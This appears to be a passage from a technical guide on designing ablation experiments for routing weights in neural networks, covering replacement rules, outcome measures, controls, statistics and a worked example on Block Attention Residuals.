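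The second step catches components whose estimates were too high, but it misses those whose estimates were too low, since they are never tested. Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of these false negatives.

One reason a gradient can underestimate the effect of an ablation is a saturated softmax, in which one source holds nearly all the weight. Suppose two sources have weights of 0.99 and 0.01 and contents of 1 and 0, and the output is their weighted sum, 0.99. The gradient of the output with respect to the first source's score is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. Based on this gradient, lowering the score by 5 should lower the output by only 0.05, but it actually lowers the weight to 0.40 and the output by 0.59. The gradient is therefore close to zero for sources that hold nearly all the weight, which are the ones a routing ablation is most likely to target.

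Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after it. The same idea suits routing ablation, since the experimenter can work out the new weights in advance. The first-order estimate derived in the previous section is the change in each weight times the gradient with respect to that weight, summed over all the weights. In the example, it correctly predicts a fall of 0.99 when the first source loses all its weight. Working from the scores would not work here, because the change in score is infinite.

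The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and an opposing effect through later layers. If the two nearly cancel in the estimate, a small error in either can make an important component look negligible. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. They also patch random subsets of the low-ranked components to put a statistical bound on the size of any effect they missed.

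A gradient screen, like single-layer cuts, can miss connections that are redundant across layers. Its first-order estimate for a window of layers is the sum of the estimates for the separate connections. If each layer can stand in for the others, these estimates and their sum may all be small, even if cutting the whole window would stop the network from answering correctly. Anyone who suspects this kind of redundancy is better off running the broad cuts directly.

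### What to put in the source's place

In the table, as before, A is the total weight of the family being cut, f is that family's average content, and r is the average content of the remaining sources.

| Replacement rule | Mixture after the cut | Question it answers | Departure from normal operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set scores to minus infinity before the softmax | r | What happens if the network must choose among the other sources? | Small when A is small; otherwise the other sources enter at unusual strength |
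| Set weights to zero after the softmax | (1 − A) r | What does the family add directly, if nothing fills the gap? | Weights no longer sum to one, and the mixture may shrink |
| Move the weight to an empty slot | (1 − A) r | The same, in a network that can choose to read nothing | Smaller if the network often used the slot in training |
| Make all weights equal | The plain average of all sources | Does it matter how the network distributes its weight? | Large if the normal weights are concentrated |
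| Keep the weights, insert average content | A × (average f) + (1 − A) r | Does it matter how the content varies between inputs? | Usual strength, but the average may resemble no real input |
| Keep the weights, insert content from another input | A × (f from that input) + (1 − A) r | Does it matter that the content belongs to this input? | Realistic content that may contradict the other sources |
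| Keep the weights, insert an optimised constant | A × (constant) + (1 − A) r | How well could the network do without information from the family? | Possibly unnatural content, but chosen to do the least harm |

The standard way to block tokens in attention is to set their scores to minus infinity, because this gives exactly the weights that the softmax would have produced without them. This fails if the cut blocks every token that the reading token can see, since the softmax then divides zero by zero. Some code adds a large negative number to the blocked scores instead. If every score is blocked, the cut in principle removes nothing, because adding the same constant to all scores doesn't change the softmax's output.

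Zeroing a weight after the softmax produces the same mixture as moving it to an empty slot, provided that the slot contains only zeros. If the network learned to use an empty slot during training, its later layers have already received weak or empty mixtures and may handle them sensibly. But an ordinary attention head always distributes its full weight among real sources, so later layers may never have received such a mixture from it.

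Papers do not always state their replacement rule clearly. Geva and colleagues describe attention knockout as "zeroing-out" the connections between two positions, but their formula sets the scores to minus infinity, so the other weights grow. Their cut to the MLP and attention sublayers does insert zeros. Endy and colleagues describe the original method as zeroing the attention weights, then set entries to zero in Mamba, where no rescaling follows. If they cut GPT-2 using Geva and colleagues' formula, some of the differences they report between GPT-2 and Mamba could come from the replacement rule rather than the architectures. A reader with access to the code can check by adding up the surviving weights, which sum to 1 if the code renormalises and to 1 − A if it does not, where A is the total weight removed.

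Setting the weights equal does not remove any source, so it tests the effect of the learned distribution of weight. It also matters whether the experimenter imposes equal weights on a finished network, which was not trained with them, or trains a network with them from the start, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did for their baseline.

### Replacing the content

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why inserted content can give misleading results. Replacing a component's output deletes the information it carried about the current input, which is the effect most experimenters want to measure. The replacement may also add false information, an effect Li and Janson call spoofing. It can make the network treat the input as a different one, or conflict with the other components and put later layers into states that did not occur in training.

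To reduce the loss that the replacement causes, researchers search for the constant that keeps the network's output closest to normal across a set of inputs. They start from the average output and adjust it by gradient descent. The constant holds no information about any particular input, so the remaining loss is the least that any input-independent replacement could cause.

One study tested several replacements for the outputs of attention heads and MLP sublayers in a small version of GPT-2, including an optimised constant. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the median component, the loss with the optimised constant was 11.1% of the loss with zeros, 33.0% of the loss with the average output and 17.7% of the loss with the output from another input. If the optimised constant is a fair measure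 of deletion, roughly nine tenths of the damage from inserting zeros came from something other than the deletion. These figures are for whole components on one task, so the proportions could be quite different for a routing weight.

They also compared each replacement's ranking of the components with the ranking from a more targeted method, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. This removes only the information the task depends on. The rank correlation with the targeted method was 0.907 for the optimised constant, about 0.83 for average content and for content from another input, and 0.590 for zeros. Changing the names works well here, but for many tasks nobody can construct a similar counterpart to each input.

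Whether an optimised constant is the right replacement depends on the purpose of the experiment. Suppose a source supplies the same vector on every input and later layers need that vector. An average or optimised replacement reproduces it, so the measured effect is zero, which is the result an experimenter would want when asking what information the source supplies about the input. An experimenter who plans to delete the source from the network would want to insert zeros instead, because this reveals that later layers depend on the vector.

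Something like spoofing may explain an odd result from Shi and colleagues. When they blocked attention between images and text while π0.5 was processing its inputs, success on LIBERO-10 fell from 93.5% to zero. When they also blocked attention from the action tokens to the text, success rose to 71.5%. The text vectors had formed without information from the images, and they may have passed misleading information to the action tokens until the second cut blocked it. But the second cut did not help on any of the three other sets of tasks, and on one it lowered success from 71.5% to 46.0%.

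### The same cut under two rules

Few studies apply two replacement rules to the same routing weight. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) does so in a language model with 6.9 million parameters and four modules that can communicate only through one shared channel. In each of four rounds, every module writes a message, and a softmax distributes weight over the four messages and an empty slot. All modules then receive the weighted sum.

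The model answers questions such as "Where is the football?" One module can look up who holds each object, and another can look up where each person is. The second module answers the question, so it needs a message from the first, which is the source here. In the last round of messages that any module reads, the source held between 95.6% and 99.5% of the routing weight on average, depending on the model and the direction of the question.

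He and Wu set the source's weight to zero in that round. Across four trained models, the number of correct answers out of 512 changed as follows.

| Condition | Correct answers out of 512, range over four models |
|---|---|
| No cut | 333–364 |
| Source's weight moved to the empty slot | 198–236 |
| Other weights renormalised | 168–266 |

Both rules show that the models depend on the source's message, but they give different estimates of how much. Scores across the models span 38 answers with the empty slot and 98 with renormalisation. The lowest renormalisation score is below every empty-slot score, and the highest is above them all. Renormalising therefore did more harm than the empty slot in at least one model and less in at least one other, so neither rule is the stricter test for every model.

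Renormalisation may have given less consistent results because its effect depends on a small remainder of weight that training probably did little to constrain. When the empty slot replaces the removed connections, the modules receive almost nothing. Renormalising scales up the remaining 0.5% to 4.4% of the weight by a factor of roughly 20 to 200. If most of this remainder was on the empty slot, the modules still receive very little. If it was on another module, they receive that module's message at nearly full strength, although it may have nothing to do with the question.

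On the same questions, the scope of the cut had a larger effect than the rule. When He and Wu zeroed everything the modules received through the channel, in every round and for every word of the answer, only 116 to 143 answers were correct. Cutting only one message in one round had left part of the dependence in place.

They also compared types of replacement content for this broader cut on another 512 questions, of which the intact models answered 332 to 404 correctly. After the cut, the models answered 117 to 140 correctly with zeros, 115 to 131 with average content and 108 to 120 with content from another input. The choice hardly mattered because the models could not answer these questions reliably without the real message. It did matter for questions that one module could answer from its own memory. On those, zeros and average content changed the number of correct answers by between −14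 and +17, while content from another input reduced it by 8 to 76. Missing information can't explain that loss, so it looks like spoofing.

Because the task is artificial, He and Wu could calculate how well an ideal predictor would do without the channel. It would answer 238 or 271 of the 512 questions correctly, depending on the data. With zeros in the channel, the models answered 98 to 154 fewer questions correctly than the ideal predictor would. One model lost 215 correct answers, and the missing information accounts for only 61 of them. The other 154 were lost because of how the trained model behaves when the channel is empty, but an experimenter could easily attribute them to information that the channel had carried.

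He and Wu also trained versions of the models with a fixed weight of one fifth on each message and on the empty slot. These versions answered 333 to 370 questions correctly, about as many as the models with learned weights, and turning the channel off lowered both groups' scores by about the same amount. The models evidently need the channel but can use it without learned weights.

### Freezing or recomputing later routing

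A cut at one layer changes the vectors that later layers use to compute routing weights. A later attention head may then attend to different tokens, or a later router may route tokens to different experts. The experimenter can let the later weights change or hold them at their values from the uncut run.

Recomputing the later routing weights should be the default, because a source's causal contribution includes its effects on later routing. Freezing them measures only the part of the effect that reaches the output without changing later routing. It also pairs weights and vectors that the network would not produce together, since the later weights were computed from different vectors.

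The two approaches can give opposite results. In He and Wu's model, a message acts almost entirely by changing what the receiving module looks up in its own memory. When they replaced the message with one from another input, the answer nearly always changed. When they then restored the module's original queries, the module chose its original memory record again, and the original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. An experimenter who had frozen that later lookup would have concluded that the message had no effect.

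Freezing is useful for tracing a path. Sharma and colleagues patched a vector in Mamba while holding selected later computations at their pre-patch values. They also ran the patch without freezing those computations. The difference in the patch's effect between the two runs showed how much of it passed through the frozen computations.

An experimenter can also freeze later computation by accident. If they apply a cut only while the model generates its answer, the KV cache keeps the prompt's original keys and values. This works for testing what the answer tokens attend to, as Shi and colleagues did when they separated the reading stage from the generation of actions. To test how the prompt's tokens use one another, the experimenter has to apply the cut while the model processes the prompt and rebuild the cache.

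## Choosing the outcome measure, the controls and the sample size

Even after the experimenter has chosen what to cut, the result depends on what counts as a change in the output. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examined how much such choices matter in circuit discovery, the search for the set of connections behind a behaviour. The study ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on a small version of GPT-2 that had to complete a sentence with the right name. Of these, 7,561 found a circuit, and fixed rules turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers produce the behaviour and how widely it is spread.

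Two analyses picked at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was that the behaviour is in the early layers, and the second most common was that it is in the late layers. Fixing the outcome measure reduced the disagreement to 59.4%, whereas fixing the ablation method reduced it only to 70.1%. These figures come from one model and one task, and about half of the analyses that found a circuit used the same outcome measure.

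### Five measures of the output

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of correct answers | Gains and losses that cancel out |
| Changed answers | Share of inputs whose top answer differs from the uncut run | Whether the changes help or harm |
| Log-probability drop | Fall in the log-probability of the correct answer | Whether wrong answers became less likely too |
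| Score margin | Correct answer's score minus a chosen rival's, before the softmax | Shifts towards any other answer |
| KL divergence | Distance between the full output distributions with and without the cut | Whether the shift has anything to do with the task |

Accuracy can stay almost the same even when many individual answers change. In one of Javadov's tests, removing the most recently completed block from the routing moved accuracy on 200 four-choice questions from 0.540 to 0.545, a gain of one correct answer, yet 18 answers changed. The removal corrected about as many answers as it made wrong, which could happen if the top choices had nearly equal scores on many of those questions.

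Accuracy also stops registering damage once it falls to chance, which is 0.25 with four options. When Javadov left only the embedding in the routing, accuracy fell to 0.215 and the log-probability of the correct answer fell by 25.0. With only the completed blocks, accuracy was 0.175 and the log-probability fell by 7.3. The two measures rank these cuts in opposite orders, but both accuracies are below chance, so the difference between them is weak evidence of which cut did more damage.

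The log-probability drop has a different weakness. It can be large even when the network is no worse at choosing between the correct name and a rival. Suppose a network gives the correct name a probability of 0.6 and the rival 0.3, and a cut lowers these to 0.06 and 0.03. The log-probability of the correct name falls by 2.3, but the score margin between the two names stays the same.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, show that the choice of measure can change a conclusion. They gave a large version of GPT-2 factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", replaced the subject with a different one, and then restored the original MLP outputs at one token position at a time. The effects at the subject's last token added up to 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by the probability of the correct answer, but only 1.22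 times when measured by the score margin. When they corrupted the subject with noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the choice of measure determined which position looked more important.

Probability can also hide a component that harms performance. In the name-completion task, one attention head in the small GPT-2 lowers the correct name's score. Under Zhang and Nanda's altered prompts, that name had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring the head could lower it by at most 0.03. The measured fall of 0.022 was too small to stand out, but the head's effect was clear in the score margin. Ablation can have a similar problem when the probability starts near 1. If the uncut network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98, removing a harmful source can raise it by at most 0.02.

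Zhang and Nanda recommend the score margin and consider KL divergence reasonable too. KL divergence is never negative, so even a meaningless disturbance produces a positive average. The KL divergence from an ablation should therefore be compared with that from a control, not with zero.

When a model writes free text, the experimenter also has to decide how to count missing answers. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied whether models give up correct answers when a user objects. In one small model, emotional objections caused fewer switches to a wrong answer than plain ones, with an odds ratio of 0.41. Counting withdrawn answers as well raised the ratio to 1.47, though this reversal was not statistically significant. Ablation can also make a model stop answering, so it helps to count wrong and missing answers separately.

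If the task used in a routing ablation has a definite correct answer, the best main measure is probably the correct answer's score minus the score of a rival answer chosen in advance. Changed answers and KL divergence can then show whether the ablation had effects that don't appear in this margin.

### Controls and what they rule out

| Control | Alternative explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| A no-op run, with the intervention code active but nothing removed | The code changes the output by itself |
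| The same cut in a network whose routing was never learned | The pattern comes from the architecture or the procedure |
| Removal of equally many random sources | Any cut of this size would have the same effect |
| Blocking other connections in the same layers | These layers are sensitive to any cut |
| A random perturbation of equal size | Any disturbance this large would have the same effect |
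| An unrelated task that should survive | The cut damages the network in general |

A no-op run must reproduce the normal output to within rounding error. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, rewrote a model's attention code to block connections, then checked 48 inputs with nothing blocked and found that the scores differed from the originals by at most 0.00006. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) used four kinds of no-op, including adding a zero vector and replacing an internal vector with a stored copy of itself. Adding zero would not reveal a mistake in how the code stores vectors, so it makes sense to use a no-op that runs as much of the real procedure as possible.

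Engmann and colleagues also confirmed that the loss returned to normal after they switched an ablation off. This catches code that leaves an ablation on for the next run. To catch ablations that remove nothing, they checked that ablating an expert had more effect at tokens that used it than at tokens that did not.

Runs with and without ablation need the same software and numerical precision, because both can affect the results. Aamir and Bin Adil found that Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetitive loops in 13% of conversations when run in their ablation tool, compared with under 1% in their usual software. In a separate check, switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed 10% to 12% of the outcome labels.

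For a control with unlearned routing, an experimenter can impose a fixed formula, as Javadov did, or repeat the analysis on the same architecture with random parameters, following *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025).

Random sources are a useful control only if the experimenter draws enough sets of them. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied a model that answers questions about images. They selected sets of 100 heads by their attention to relevant parts of an image and compared each set with random sets from the same layers. One test redirected the heads' attention to see whether the answer changed accordingly. Single random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84, and no selected set clearly beat its random counterparts. The other test blocked the heads' attention to the image. The random sets averaged close to zero in this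 test, and one selected set scored 0.126, higher than all 250 random sets.

A single random set would have been enough for the blocking test, but in the redirection test it could have supported almost any conclusion, depending on which set was drawn. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) recommends at least five random sets if the control's effect is large or has an unexpected sign, and accepts one if the effect is small. But one set cannot show how much the effect varies between sets, so using several is safer even when the effect is small.

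The random sets should also match the chosen sources in routing mass, since removing sources with little weight usually has little effect. Kadir and Sonntag added such a match for attention to the image, and the effects of blocking remained. A network with only four source families has almost no alternative sets to draw at random, so the practical comparison is to remove each of the other families in turn.

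An unrelated task is a useful control only if the network does well enough on it for damage to lower its score. Kadir and Sonntag first used images that matched none of the answer options. Blocking attention barely changed the results, so the control subtracted almost nothing from the main effect. They then used questions that the model could answer from text alone. When they blocked attention to the text in heads chosen to cause general damage, performance on these questions fell by 0.23 to 0.78, so this control could detect harm.

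### How many examples

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n independent questions as √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 0.54 on 200 questions, this is 0.035. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 0.07.

If two accuracies like these came from separate sets of questions, the interval for their difference would be about ±0.10. An ablation runs the same inputs twice, so a paired analysis can calculate the standard error from the difference on each input. This removes the variation between easy and hard inputs. In Javadov's test with 18 changed answers, at most 17 can have switched between right and wrong, because a net gain of one requires an odd number of switches. The paired interval is therefore no wider than about ±0.04, but the data are still compatible with a loss of up to 3.5 percentage points.

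For log-probability drops, the experimenter can divide the mean paired difference by the standard deviation of the differences to get a standardised difference, often reported as Cohen's d. When the effect is small, the standard error of d is about 1/√n, so the 95% interval at n = 200 is about ±0.14. A result near zero is therefore still compatible with a real effect of about a seventh of a standard deviation.

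*Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) estimates that a study with n examples has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of approximately 2.9/√n standard deviations. With 200 examples, this is about 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting an effect half that size takes four times as many examples.

Testing more cuts requires a stricter p-value threshold, and therefore more examples. Four source families, two sublayers and three depth ranges give 24 cuts to test. If none of them had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be 71%. To keep that chance at 5%, each test needs a p-value below 0.05/24, or about 0.002. At this threshold, 200 examples give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.28 standard deviations, and detecting 0.2 takes about 385 examples. Holm's method is slightly less strict but still limits the chance of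 any false positive to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/24, the next with 0.05/23 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

The same arithmetic applies to random sets. Kadir and Sonntag calculate p as (b + 1)/(R + 1), where R is the number of random sets and b is how many of them score at least as high as the chosen set. With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p is 0.048. A p of 0.05/24 or lower requires at least 479 sets.

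The statistical test depends on the outcome measure. For log-probability drops, a paired t-test is standard, but a few inputs with very large drops can dominate the mean. Engmann and colleagues therefore also required a significant result from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences instead of their sizes. For right and wrong answers, McNemar's test compares the number of inputs the network gets right only with the cut to the number it gets right only without it.

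Pairing changes the precision of a comparison without changing the size of the difference. Aamir and Bin Adil report similar overall rates for two kinds of objection, 19.5% and 18.8%, but McNemar's test found a clear difference between them. Of 339 questions, 10 led to a switch only after an emotional objection and 33 only after a plain one. These counts imply a difference of 6.8 percentage points, but the overall rates differ by only 0.7, so the overall rates must count different outcomes or different questions.

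### Related examples and selected sources

These intervals are valid only if the examples are independent. Suppose the 200 prompts are five paraphrases of each of 40 questions, and results for paraphrases of the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The effective sample size is then 200/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 67, and the interval on an accuracy of 0.54 widens from ±0.07 to ±0.12. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

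The usual remedy is to resample whole questions, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. In the example, the experimenter draws 40 questions with replacement, keeps all five paraphrases of each, and recalculates the average effect. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages gives the confidence interval. Tokens from the same document also need to be resampled together.

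Picking the sources with the largest estimated effects also tends to overstate those effects. If 24 cuts have no real effect and each estimate has a standard error of 0.07, the largest estimate will still average about 0.14. The experimenter should therefore choose sources on one set of data and estimate their effects on another, as Khan and colleagues did using different types of question.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, show how unstable the selection of important connections can be. In the small GPT-2, the effect of a typical connection varied between inputs with a standard deviation of about half its mean. Averaging over 200 independent inputs would estimate such an effect to within about 7%. But when they repeated circuit discovery on resampled data, using gradient-based estimates, the average overlap between two circuits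 (the connections found in both as a share of those found in either) was only 0.56. The effect of a source chosen in advance can therefore be well established even when a list of the most important sources is not. They tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap of at least 0.8 across at least 100 resamples before calling a circuit stable.

### Comparing weight with effect

To compare routing weights fairly with the effects of ablating them, the experimenter needs to measure both for the same connections, at the same positions and layers, on the same examples and in the same groups.

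The result can depend on the token positions where attention is blocked. In one of Kadir and Sonntag's head sets, blocking attention to the image at every token lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.126. Blocking it only at the question and answer options lowered the probability by 0.140, and blocking it only at the last token had no effect. If a study measured attention weights at the last token but blocked attention at every token, the weights and the effect could disagree simply because they came from different positions.

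Javadov's comparison averages the effects over all 200 examples but measures the final-token masses only on the correctly answered ones. It would be better to record the weights on every example, at every position where the cut applies. For a family of sources removed together, the matching weight is the family's total, because an average per member would understate the importance of large families.

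The ablation should also block the same connections whose attention is measured. Khan and colleagues studied a model that chooses between answer options, each with a name and a description, and reads a score from a marker token in front of each option. Across 13 windows of four layers, the attention from markers to names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking those connections. Across 448 individual heads, the correlation between attention and the effect of ablation was 0.01, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.11. Khan and colleagues conclude that attention predicts these effects fairly well for layers but poorly for heads. However, the test on heads replaced each head's entire output, not just what it reads from names, and used a different outcome measure. A matched test would block only the connections to names, one head at a time.

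Once the two lists have matching entries, a rank correlation measures how closely their orderings agree. Javadov reports a sharp dissociation between mass and causal importance, because the pathways with the most mass did not have the largest effects. Yet across the eight combinations of family and sublayer, the rank correlation is about 0.74. The four combinations with the least mass also had the four smallest effects, so mass separated the minor pathways from the major ones but did not identify the most important. With only eight points, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.95, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no relationship to a very close one.

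Resampling the examples and recalculating both lists gives a different interval, which shows how precisely the correlation is known for these sources but not whether other sources would follow the same pattern.

A correlation near zero can also result from noisy effect estimates. Only 21 of the 448 heads in Khan and colleagues' test changed the score gap by more than one point from its average of 7.5, so the order of the remaining heads may be largely noise. The experimenter can check this by estimating the effects separately on two halves of the data. If the heads rank differently in the two halves, no routing weight could predict the ranking well.

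Pooling layers can hide a disagreement between weight and effect. Suppose that in one layer two sources have weights of 0.1 and 0.2 and effects of 0.4 and 0.2. In the next layer, they have weights of 0.3 and 0.4 and effects of 1.2 and 1.0. Within each layer, the source with more weight has less effect, but the rank correlation over all four pairs is +0.6 because both weights and effects are larger in the second layer.

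Averaging can also make a source's weight disagree with the effect of ablating it. A source may receive a high weight only at the few tokens where the network needs it, so its average weight is small. In the final layer of one MoE model, Engmann and colleagues found that an expert's weight at a given token helped predict the effect of removing it there, while its average weight across the text did not.

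Pooling can reverse a comparison with a control. In Mahale's pooled results, statements derived from discovered circuits disagreed more often than those from random circuits (73% against 68%), but among circuits of the same size they disagreed less often (27% against 42%). It is therefore worth calculating the correlation within each layer, and within each example where possible, before averaging.

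## Worked example: routing between layers in Block Attention Residuals

Several earlier examples came from Javadov, who asked whether the routing weights in Block Attention Residuals show which earlier layers a network depends on. The design suits this test because each mixing step in the networks studied has only two to eight sources, so an experimenter can ablate every source family at every depth and compare the effects with the weights.

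### How the design mixes earlier layers

A standard transformer adds up the embedding and all earlier outputs with fixed weights of one. Chen and colleagues at Moonshot point out that this total keeps growing with depth, so later sublayers must produce ever larger outputs to influence it. They replace the fixed weights with the softmax over earlier outputs described at the start. Every sublayer's query vector starts at zero, which gives all sources equal weight, so any differences in weight develop during training.

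In the block version, the first sublayer of a block mixes the embedding with the totals of the completed blocks, and later sublayers also mix in the current block's partial total. All outputs within a block share one routing weight, so cutting that weight removes the whole block and cannot isolate a single sublayer.

The largest model that Chen and colleagues trained with this design has 48 billion parameters and 54 sublayers in nine blocks. It matched or beat an identically trained standard model on all 15 benchmarks they report. From experiments on smaller models, they estimate that a standard model would need 1.25 times as much computation to match the block version's loss.

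Moonshot has since used Attention Residuals in Kimi K3, a much larger model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as Kimi (2026) announced and the model's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), confirms. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists a block size of 12 in K3's configuration file, so K3 evidently has the block version. According to Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Attention Residuals add about 4% overhead to training the model and 2% to running it. For K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, the same notes describe new attention modules in 24 of the 93 layers and mention no change to the residual connections. Anyone can download K3 and record its routing weights, so whether those weights reveal what the model depends on is a practical question.

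### What the Kimi team read from the weights

Chen and colleagues plotted the learned weights, averaged over tokens, of a model with 16 attention and 16 MLP sublayers. Sublayers generally gave the most weight to their immediate predecessor, though a few drew on much earlier ones. The embedding received noticeable weight at all depths, especially before attention sublayers. MLP sublayers concentrated their weight on recent outputs, while attention sublayers spread it more widely. They call this consistent with attention moving information across layers while MLPs work locally. The block version showed the same patterns with sharper weights.

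These observations all come from networks with nothing removed. Chen and colleagues addressed a related question by training new versions of the model with parts of the design removed. The standard model had a loss of 1.766, and the model with full Attention Residuals had a loss of 1.737. When each sublayer could draw only on the embedding and the eight most recent outputs, the loss was 1.764, so nearly all the benefit disappeared. This suggests that access to distant sublayers is valuable even though the largest weights usually go to the nearest one. But the restriction is harsh, because this version has no running total to carry the older outputs forward.

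Another version learned one fixed weight for each connection instead of computing the weights from the input. Its loss was 1.749, so more than half of the improvement did not require weights that vary with the input. DenseFormer, an earlier design that also used fixed learned weights, did no better than the standard model (1.767), so how a network learns and applies fixed weights evidently matters too.

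Finding out which sources a trained network depends on requires removing them while it runs, as Javadov did. Training a network without a source instead shows how well a network can learn to work without that source.

### Two checkpoints and one retrieval task

Javadov used two public networks from an independent implementation of the design, which Luo and Cai (2025) describe in *Open Attention Residuals*. Each has 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers. The first learned its routing from the start of training. The second, the control, is a standard transformer that Javadov loaded into the same code. Its routing queries are all zero, and the code adds a fixed bonus of b = 3 to the current block's score.

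The control's weights therefore depend only on the number of sources, S. The current block gets

e^b / (S − 1 + e^b),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, and each other source gets 1 / (S − 1 + e^b). Since e³ is about 20.1, the current block gets 20.1/21.1 = 0.953 when there are two sources and 20.1/27.1 = 0.742 when there are eight.

| Layers | Sources | Weight on current block | Weight on each other source | Families present |
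|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 2 | 0.953 | 0.047 | Embedding, current |
| 5–8 | 3 | 0.909 | 0.045 | Embedding, previous, current |
| 9–12 | 4 | 0.870 | 0.043 | All four (one older block) |
| 13–16 | 5 | 0.834 | 0.042 | All four (two older blocks) |
| 17–20 | 6 | 0.801 | 0.040 | All four (three older blocks) |
| 21–24 | 7 | 0.770 | 0.038 | All four (four older blocks) |
| 25–28 | 8 | 0.742 | 0.037 | All four (five older blocks) |

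The formula gives a mean weight of 0.840 on the current block, which matches the average Javadov recorded in both the attention and the MLP sublayers. It also reproduces the other recorded averages (0.042 for the embedding, 0.035 for the previous block and 0.083 for older blocks) if a family counts as zero in layers where it does not exist. The recording code evidently works and includes those zeros in its averages.

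The task was to look up a value in a short list. Each of 200 prompts paired two, three or four first names with values such as "red" or "falcon", then repeated one of the names. The network's answer was whichever of four options it gave the highest log-probability. The wrong options came from the other pairs in the prompt where possible, and otherwise from the wider pool of values. Without ablation, the trained network's accuracy was 0.540 and the control's was 0.560.

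Random guessing would score 0.25, but a network could do better without matching names to values. If it picked at random among the values in the prompt, it would be right half the time with two pairs, a third of the time with three and a quarter of the time with four, or about 0.36 on average. A large part of the networks' performance may therefore come from copying values from the prompt, and a cut that harms copying would look like one that harms lookup.

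Javadov masked one source family at a time and renormalised the remaining weights. Some masks applied to all sublayers and others to only the attention or only the MLP sublayers, in the whole network or in one third of its layers.

### What the cuts did

When Javadov removed the current block from every mixing step in the control, accuracy fell to 0.305 and the log-probability of the correct answer fell by 8.24. Removing any other family changed the log-probability by 0.02 or less. In the trained network, removing the embedding lowered the log-probability by 7.25, compared with 4.17 for the current block, 1.80 for older blocks and 0.08 for the previous block.

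Each cut in the next table covers only the attention sublayers or only the MLP sublayers. A negative log-probability drop means the correct answer became more likely.

| Source family | Sublayer | Trained: mass | Trained: drop | Control: mass | Control: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Attention | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.042 | 0.00 |
| Embedding | MLP | 0.228 | 6.38 | 0.042 | 0.00 |
| Previous block | Attention | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.035 | −0.01 |
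| Previous block | MLP | 0.085 | 0.06 | 0.035 | 0.00 |
| Current block | Attention | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.840 | 2.64 |
| Current block | MLP | 0.603 | 1.25 | 0.840 | 8.82 |
| Older blocks | Attention | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | 0.04 |
| Older blocks | MLP | 0.083 | −0.19 | 0.083 | −0.02 |

In the trained network's MLP sublayers, the embedding has less than half as much weight as the current block, but removing it does about five times as much damage as removing the current block. In the attention sublayers, older blocks have the most weight, but removing the current block does more damage. The previous block has 8.5% to 9.9% of the weight, and removing it barely changes the average log-probability. These results are the basis for the sharp dissociation mentioned earlier, and Javadov also concludes that the previous block has no detectable causal role.

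These results also fit poorly with Chen and colleagues' interpretation of their charts. In Javadov's network, the embedding has slightly more weight before MLP sublayers than before attention sublayers, and removing it has almost all of its effect in the MLPs. The MLPs give most of their weight to the current block, as one would expect if they worked locally, yet removing the embedding, the most distant source, has the largest effect. The two models differ in architecture and training, so this doesn't refute the earlier interpretation, but it does show how a plausible reading of a chart could be wrong.

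Javadov then restricted the cuts to the first nine layers, the next nine or the last ten. The table gives the drop in log-probability for each.

| Network and source family | Sublayer | Layers 1–9 | Layers 10–18 | Layers 19–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, embedding | Attention | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Trained, embedding | MLP | 6.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Trained, previous block | Attention | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
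| Trained, previous block | MLP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Trained, current block | Attention | 2.32 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| Trained, current block | MLP | 1.12 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Trained, older blocks | Attention | 0.08 | −0.08 | 1.73 |
| Trained, older blocks | MLP | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.20 |
| Control, current block | Attention | 2.71 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Control, current block | MLP | 7.37 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

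In the trained network, most of the damage from ablation comes from a few combinations of family, sublayer and depth. Javadov describes three patterns: early MLPs draw on the embedding, early attention (and to a lesser extent early MLPs) draws on the current block, and late attention draws on older blocks.

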